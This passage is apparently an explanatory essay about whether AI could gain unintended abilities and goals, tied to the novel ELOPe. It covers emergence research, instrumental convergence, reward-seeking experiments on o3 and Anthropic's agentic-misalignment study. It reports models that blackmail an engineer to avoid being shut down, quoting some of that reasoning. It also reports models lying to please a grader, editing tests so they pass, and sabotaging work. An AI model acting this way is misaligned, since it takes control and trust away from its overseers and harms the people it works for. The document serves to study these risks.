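Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on its random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with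 a continuous one.

The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained just one model of each size might see three failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability needs a model of the fourth size. But some smaller models could have learned it with better luck. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which no network succeeded, but it was much smaller than the size at which most did.

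They also ran an experiment that makes the famous jump in MMLU scores less impressive. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with different random numbers, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. The first group did worse than random guessing because it had not learned to answer with one of the listed options. At least in this experiment, the sudden change was largely in following the exam's format, not in knowing the subjects.

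Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside the network. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned the task did so at unpredictable points in training, and the probability they gave to the right answer rose abruptly.

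The cause was in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. To continue a repeated sequence, a model needs one head that records which token came before each position and another that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A model with only one of them gains little. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. That copy could then do most of the task.

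This is a real but very small example of an ability that appears when its last part forms, and nobody designed either part. It also means that two companies could train models the same way and get different skills. They might never find out, because training a leading model is too expensive to repeat with another random seed. Luck probably matters less for a large model's basic skills, since larger models learned these tasks earlier and more reliably, but it could matter more for skills that a model can barely manage.

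### Predicting an ability in advance

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that average scores across many tests are fairly easy to predict, but left the prediction of single tasks to later research. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, results got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

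Sudden jumps in ability are only one of several reasons predictions fail. Researchers' choices also matter. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models improved smoothly while another's went up and down, even though both teams used several of the same sources of training text. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may eventually make such predictions routine.

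Snell and colleagues tried the hardest version of the problem, which is to predict when an ability will appear using only models that don't have it. They fine-tuned these models by training them further on examples of the task. This made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They measured how much stronger a model had to be as they reduced the number of examples, then extended that trend to predict when the ability would appear in a model given only a handful of examples in its prompt.

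Using models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed, and were accurate to within 0.1 on all four tasks. The table shows the furthest ahead the method could predict, measured in training compute. The last column converts this into time, assuming that the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Task | Extra compute before the ability appeared | Warning time |
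|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| Maths word problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 5 months |

By comparison, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. On the same assumption, that would be more than four years' warning. But the smaller models had already begun to show the abilities being predicted.

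Five to eleven months would be enough time to prepare for a new ability if the method worked as well on the largest models, but there is little evidence yet that it does. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they could not test the prediction. They also suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

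*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when an ability will appear within a single training run. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, Howe watched for the attention head that records the previous token, and used its appearance to forecast when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns. The order in which the models formed this head closely matched the order in which they gained the ability (correlation 0.977). The median warning was about 15% of the training run. However, in an artificial language where the previous token was useful for another reason, the head also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability. Howe had to add a second condition to remove these false alarms.

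All these methods start with an ability that somebody has named. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task, and Howe needs to know the mechanism behind it. Neither method could warn a company about a skill it had not thought to test for, and Hertling's story depends on that kind of surprise.

### Hacking skills that survived a purge

In 2026, Moonshot tried to keep hacking ability out of its leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only partly succeeded. Material about hacking had ended up in the text and practice tasks it used for training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed this material before releasing the model and kept the general programming tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81% on the company's own test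 of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. The released model still did better than its predecessor.

Removing the material therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points but left most of the skill in place, probably because hacking and programming overlap. Fixing a fault in a program requires working out what the program does with unexpected input, and so does attacking it. Filtering out the training data that teaches this would also make the model a worse programmer.

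As with arithmetic, the choice of score affects how small the filter's effect looks. The filter doubled the model's error rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The comparison with the predecessor, Kimi K3, is rough because the filter may have missed some of the material and the models differ in other ways. In an outside evaluation reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it couldn't run any code it liked on the target, which is an attacker's real goal, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 tasks on average. A model that went from partial to complete attacks could seem to have gained a new ability overnight, although its score had been rising for some time.

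Kimi is good evidence that an AI can gain abilities its developer didn't intend, at least single ones. Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming and worse at hacking, but got one that was very good at both. The company expected the problem and had a test ready, so the case is weak evidence that such abilities emerge by surprise.

### Skills that nobody has looked for

Some claims about unplanned abilities are much harder to settle. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, might have emerged spontaneously in language models, because they passed tests that psychologists give to children. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories in these tests made GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the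 model still answered that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. A model may pass the standard tests because its training text describes them so often, so the claim remains in dispute. The question matters for a program like ELOPe, which has to predict how a recipient will react to an email.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues more broadly that language models have at best shown emergent capability, and that nobody has demonstrated emergent intelligence in them. A pocket calculator, for example, is very capable, but only because engineers gave it efficient methods for each kind of sum. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an accidental general AI, because such an AI would need only the capability.

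Ganguli and colleagues give an example that is closer to an email program. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Ganguli and colleagues also found that larger language models were better at recommending things to users, despite almost no training for that task. This is the reverse of what Hertling imagined, which was a recommendation engine that learned to handle language.

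Both examples depend on a general model that somebody had already built on purpose. But an email team using such a model today could easily release a feature with skills that nobody on the team had intended or tested. Those skills might stay unused for years, since a program that can do something does not necessarily have a goal that would lead it to do so.

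## Can ordinary software come to pursue goals that nobody intended?

David gives ELOPe only one goal, to maximise the project's success. It goes on to protect itself, lock inquisitive employees out of their accounts and arm a data centre, none of which he told it to do. Three years before the novel came out, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how such behaviour could follow from a goal that looks harmless.

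### A chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro (2008) uses the example of a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, he predicts that without very careful design the robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He later summarized the argument in a few sentences in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot can't play chess when it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on. If more computers would help it play better, it should try to get them. It should also resist any change to its goal, since it would play less chess if it wanted to play draughts instead.

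The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to some further goal. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that a few such goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation and keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent could pursue self-preservation for this reason without fearing death. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, even though doing so helps them pursue their other goals.

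A small calculation shows how this would work for ELOPe. Suppose it wins 50 servers a week for the project, and the executives will decide at the end of the second week whether to shut it down. If ELOPe carries on as usual, the chance of a shutdown is 60%. Alternatively, it can spend the first week rewriting emails about the decision, which wins no servers but cuts the chance to 10%. After the decision, 50 weeks of the year remain. The expected number of servers over the whole year is then:

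Carrying on: 100 + 0.4 × 50 × 50 = 1,100

Interfering: 50 + 0.9 × 50 × 50 = 2,300

A program that chooses the plan with the higher number will interfere, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. It would still interfere if discovery meant certain shutdown at the end of the second week, as long as the chance of discovery was below about 53%.

Which plan is better depends on how far ahead the goal extends. If only the first two weeks count, carrying on yields 100 servers and interfering yields 50. The two plans tie at four weeks, and after that interfering does better. David's directive has no end date, which makes it much more dangerous than an instruction to win as many servers as possible within two weeks.

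Omohundro allows some exceptions, such as a program whose goal is to turn itself off. He also warns that much depends on how the programmer writes the goal. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize its own count of wins, it can stop playing and increase the count directly. In the novel, ELOPe could have done the same if David had defined success as a number in a project database.

### What an email filter lacked in 2011

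To protect itself in this way, a program has to be able to plan, which means comparing possible actions by predicting their results. It also needs a model of its own situation, so that it can predict that a particular executive's decision would stop it from running. Finally, it needs some way to affect that decision.

An email filter in 2011 already had the last of these, since it could delay, hide or delete any message that passed through it, including one that proposed replacing the filter. But a spam filter only calculates the probability that a message is spam and moves the message if that probability is high enough. The calculation doesn't consider whether the filter will be shut down, so the filter has no preference between being shut down and staying in use.

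Engineers had designed the filter for a purpose, but that doesn't mean the filter itself had a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. The cap's designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The researchers count a program as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some internal standard.

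A chess program meets that definition, and by 2011 the best ones played far better than any human. They still never acted to prevent anyone from closing them, because they searched only through chess moves. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog at Utrecht University, criticises Omohundro along these lines for treating existing AIs as goal-seeking systems in the wider sense. The criticism is fair for the software of that time, but Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can model the future effects of their actions.

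ELOPe starts out much like the chess program, searching through possible wordings for the most persuasive one. Its first acts of self-protection don't need planning. David's code makes it change any message that mentions ELOPe so that the message favours the project, and that would include a proposal to shut ELOPe down. Locking an auditor out of his account does need planning, because ELOPe has to infer that his paper records could lead to a meeting, and the meeting to a shutdown.

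The plot has a gap, because a goal can lead a capable planner to protect itself but can't turn a text filter into a planner. Omohundro's argument partly fills this gap. A program that can plan a little may calculate that better code and more servers would help it reach its goal, and in the novel ELOPe gets both. But ELOPe would still need some initial ability to plan outside email, which the directive doesn't provide.

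Today's large language models come with that ability. They have learned from their training text what servers, budgets and shutdowns are, they can write plans, and developers routinely connect them to email and other tools. The same directive that would have done nothing in a spam filter could therefore have serious effects if a programmer gave it to a modern agent.

### Is power-seeking the default?

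Several philosophers think that Omohundro and Bostrom move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone claiming AI threatens humanity would have to show that many AI systems will pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower everybody else. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis.

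In the server example, ELOPe gains 1,200 servers by interfering. If it also counted deceiving the executives as a loss equal to 1,500 servers, it would accept their decision. But David gave it no such second value, and his directive requires deception. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against the general claim than against the novel.

Researchers have also tried to prove the general claim mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, a robot can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If its preferences are random, shutdown will be its favourite state only a quarter of the time, and it will avoid shutdown the rest of the time. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leaves open all the possibilities of another and some extra ones, then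 at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with six connected states in which the robot counts sheep. Once there, the robot can never leave Dreamland. Its favourite state is now in Dreamland in six cases out of nine, so by the same reasoning most robots would go there and stay. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would see little difference between six ways of counting sheep, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. This seems correct, since developers train a system towards particular behaviour rather than choosing its preferences at random.

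Other philosophers take positions in between. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis and accepts that many agents would share some instrumental goals, such as keeping options open, but he does not think power is one of them. Disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that, in a limited sense, rational agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power by default. It says the critics found a lack of support for the claim, not evidence against it, and agrees that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof.

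Most of this dispute is about whether AI would take over the world, but a story like Hertling's needs only one program, at one company, that acts to avoid a shutdown. A program would do so if surviving helped it achieve its goal and none of its other goals outweighed that benefit.

It is harder to say whether a language model has such competing values. Thorstad thinks language models are a reason for optimism, because they learn a lot about morality from text. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with a goal, tools and a deadline.

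### Goals that come from training

A program can also acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it. Developers choose how to score a neural network's behaviour, and training then adjusts the network to improve that score. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with an internal goal other than scoring well.

One example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training are red. A program that has learned to seek doors and one that has learned to seek red things will get the same scores. The difference appears only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where the one that seeks red things might skilfully find its way to the nearest red object.

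Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for how well they passed on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things. People sometimes decide not to have children, for example. The researchers don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and they say the conditions under which training produces an optimiser are very poorly understood.

Simple programs have since made mistakes of this kind. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys in a game. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model, which has absorbed most areas of human knowledge, would make such a crude mistake. An email program might make a subtler one. Suppose a company trains it on exchanges in which everyone who replied "yes" went on to do what the sender had asked. The program might learn to get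 people to write "yes" rather than to act, and nobody would notice until it emailed people who agreed but didn't follow through.

### Pleasing the grader

A more worrying possibility arises in reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, rather than learn to do what its developers want. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

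Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Python treats the two kinds of quotation mark alike, so the copies' choices reveal whose preference has more influence. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap between them:

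Gap = rate when the grader favours the choice − rate when the grader opposes it

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader's influence grew during the run, on average across 14 coding tests, whether they set it against users, company leaders or a fictional European law. In contests that didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

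They then used the method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

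In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader favored. The late version therefore tended to lie when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty but the grader favored lying. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The evidence is from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the growth in the grader's influence was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Still, nobody at OpenAI set out to build a model that would break promises to please a grader, so the results are decent evidence that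 ordinary training can produce an unintended goal, or at least something that works like one.

### The model that read the company's email

The experiment closest to Hertling's novel is "agentic misalignment", which Anthropic published in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that the researchers simulated a company and gave AI models control of an email account. Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an earlier description of the scenario from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, in which the model could infer from the emails that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair.

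Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models in all and found seriously harmful behaviour in models from many developers. The highest rate of blackmail was 96%, for Opus 4, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem. Related tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

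*Teaching Claude Why*, a follow-up study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), includes an example of a model's reasoning. In this version, the model has the goal of serving American interests, and a man named Kyle is about to wipe it. The model writes that using his affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", meaning its ability to serve those interests. It then decides to go ahead. This is almost exactly Omohundro's chess argument, with serving American interests as the goal instead of winning at chess. Like ELOPe, the model could only read and send email.

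### Was it only playing a part?

The setting was contrived, since employees rarely learn on the same day that a colleague is about to replace them and that he has a secret. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A blackmail rate of 96% in a scene designed for this purpose is very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. But if a company runs agents on all its employees' mail for years, one agent will eventually read about both a planned replacement and somebody's secret.

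Another objection is that the researchers left the model few options. It had no access to other systems, and the emails suggested that an employee had already tried legitimate persuasion and failed. These conditions made blackmail tempting, but it was not the only possible choice. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of a retrained model in the same situation. That model considers five options, including raising concerns with management, and chooses to accept the decision.

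The objection that the model was only role-playing is stronger, and Anthropic's later work largely supports it. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did much more harm when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a character. The name shouldn't have mattered if the model had acted only because it worked out that survival would help with its goal.

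So the experiment is weaker support for the theory of instrumental goals than it first appears. It is still good evidence that a program can act against its owners without anyone intending it, because a model that plays a villain while it controls a real email account will send real threats. Stories like Hertling's may have helped teach models to play villains. Anthropic has also published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used for monitoring AI. In 2026, AI companies disclosed, sometimes months after the event, that agents had worked around restrictions on real systems.

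### What retraining changed

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, with almost no examples of an AI using tools. The model had learned how to behave in a chat, but those lessons did not fully carry over to running an email account. This is also why GPT-4o's sensible answers to Thorstad's questions are not very reassuring.

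Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, as did examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the temptation and the AI gave advice. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
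|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also trained an experimental model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This fits the idea that the model had been imitating fictional AIs.

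Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a large improvement, but the test has become less informative, partly because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Newer models may also have read about the experiment. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that mainly tries to please its grader would do well on such tests, however it might behave when nobody was checking. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

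That last limit matters for ordinary software, because a company that adapts a model for its own product chooses the rewards itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the grader's influence on one choice of coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. An email team that rewarded a downloaded model for every server it obtained would be doing much the same thing, with managers' replies in place of the tests.

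## Does technical progress come in jumps, and could AI's?

A model that learned to win servers by any means would still have to become far more capable before it resembled ELOPe at the end of the novel. In the story, ELOPe improves faster than anyone at Avogadro can respond. History gives some idea of how often technology improves that abruptly. AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in technologies ranging from pyramids to superconductors.

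### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of extra years that progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the same level. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and today somebody reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

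The group's example is computer chess. In 2007 the best program on a Swedish rating list gained a bit over five years of progress at once. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) later put the chess jump at four years and dated it to 2008. Such figures depend partly on judgement about how to extend the old trend. Grace mentions this jump mainly because chess progress was otherwise so smooth that four years stands out.

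### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group went on updating until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Many of these were doubtful, because the earlier data was too sparse or noisy to show where the trend had been heading. But ten events caused a jump of more than a century that the researchers judged to be clear:

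| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
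| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 |

The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump and asked other people for suggestions, rather than picking the 38 trends at random. About a third of the trends had a clear jump of more than a century, and AI Impacts treats that share as something like an upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one in any given decade.

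Some of the jumps look less mysterious once their causes are clear. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range over the next sixteen years, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as ships, so the record jumped. Grace thinks somebody watching the trends could have predicted a similar jump that happened in 1957, because a missile without power for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

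AI could produce a jump in the same way. An agent may get steadily faster and better informed for years while remaining too unreliable to do long tasks unsupervised. If it then becomes reliable enough, its speed and knowledge will become useful all at once.

Grace also found that jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in its overall value. The 16 trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they delivered it more cheaply. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. General AI has to be good at most things at once, so these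 findings suggest that a very large jump in it is less likely than a jump in a particular skill.

Almost all of the ten events came from deliberate and expensive projects. The Paris Gun is the closest to an accident, though its engineers knew what they were building. The Germans wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and they broke the altitude record by a factor of about 25 only because a shell has to go very high to travel that far.

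Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet famously won a competition in 2012, but there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

### Is general AI a special case?

The historical record would matter less if AI differed from other technologies in some relevant way. AI Impacts collected arguments that AI does differ and found none convincing, though the group says the question is still open.

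The best-known argument that AI could advance in a jump is based on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two separated recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, except that ours are larger. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a small change in the brain made so much difference, a small improvement to an AI might do the same. A related argument, based only on brain size, is that adding hardware could bring disproportionate gains.

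AI Impacts replies that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and early humans may not have been dramatically better at either than their ancestors. If someone had bred apes for engineering instead, they might have obtained a mediocre engineer with a chimpanzee-sized brain long before a good one. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets a group accumulate what its members discover. This is a good reply for AI companies, because they train models directly on the work that customers want. AI Impacts also expected that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached general AI, and developers now do use enormous amounts.

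Another argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, as Byrnes believes, and that finding it would produce a jump. But large jumps are rare, even though people have invented many simple and valuable things. AI Impacts would want evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Copying and a hardware overhang both make an existing jump bigger, but neither can start one. A company that had built one general AI could run a million copies the next day, but the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a leap in audio, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

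AI Impacts also considers whether the first general AI might be impressive from the start, as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. The group thinks this is unlikely for anything people care about. If a new ability could transform the economy, people would usually have already been making progress by other means on some broader measure, such as how well a company turns resources into profit.

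The argument that a small improvement can cross an important threshold is harder to dismiss. A slightly better boat, for example, may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies by supposing that a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the gun would be much better but also much more expensive, and the jump in value for money would be small. AI companies have behaved like these manufacturers, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. But nobody would spend extra to reach a threshold they didn't know about, so this reply doesn't rule out a jump that takes everybody by surprise.

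The strongest argument in the collection concerns uneven skills. By the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to replace a human driver, it may be far better than humans at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts points out that people usually adopt a technology in part before they adopt it in full, as drivers already do when they let computers navigate. But the group concedes that some skills can't be adopted separately. A human who is steering, for example, can't use a computer's speed. Language models are extremely uneven in this way. They write many times faster than people and store far more facts, but a person who has to check all their work gets only part of the benefit.

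### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from an unremarkable AI to one far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He relied partly on the comparison with chimpanzees. He also thought that an AI able to improve its own design, which no animal can do, would use each gain to make further gains.

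Hanson answered that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements across many organisations. He saw intelligence as a large collection of skills and knowledge, so he doubted that one team could find an insight big enough to outpace the rest of the world. Rivals copy good ideas, and even a leader depends on suppliers and customers. He had argued that the world economy might one day double every few weeks or months, after a transition like the ones to farming and industry, but he objected to the idea that such rapid change would happen within a single team.

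Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, made the case for gradual progress more precise in a 2018 essay. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. Greenblatt applied the same argument to a particular case when he replied to Byrnes that companies will run an inefficient version of any new method first.

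Yudkowsky has a good answer to gradualists who cite smooth curves, which is that the curves don't show what the next model will be able to do, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. He repeated the point in November 2026, when OpenAI published several years of data on its models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes his comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the scale.

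OpenAI's graph supports him in another way. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those three years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Somebody who tracked only the loss would have seen little change for almost three years and then a leap, while users saw the models improve throughout. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be partly an accident of how OpenAI measured the loss.

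So far, the evidence favours Hanson and Christiano over Yudkowsky on their main disagreement. Several companies have strong general models, and free ones follow about three months behind the best, which would be very odd if one secret insight had made the difference. Each generation also had a slightly worse predecessor that people were already using. But Yudkowsky was closer on what general ability would require. Hanson expected it to need a huge store of separately developed skills, but it came from one fairly simple design trained on a huge amount of text.

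Gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, has become one of the most alarmed people in the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months either a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon. He reached this view by following the trends, without assuming that any of them would break.

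### The newest models against the trend

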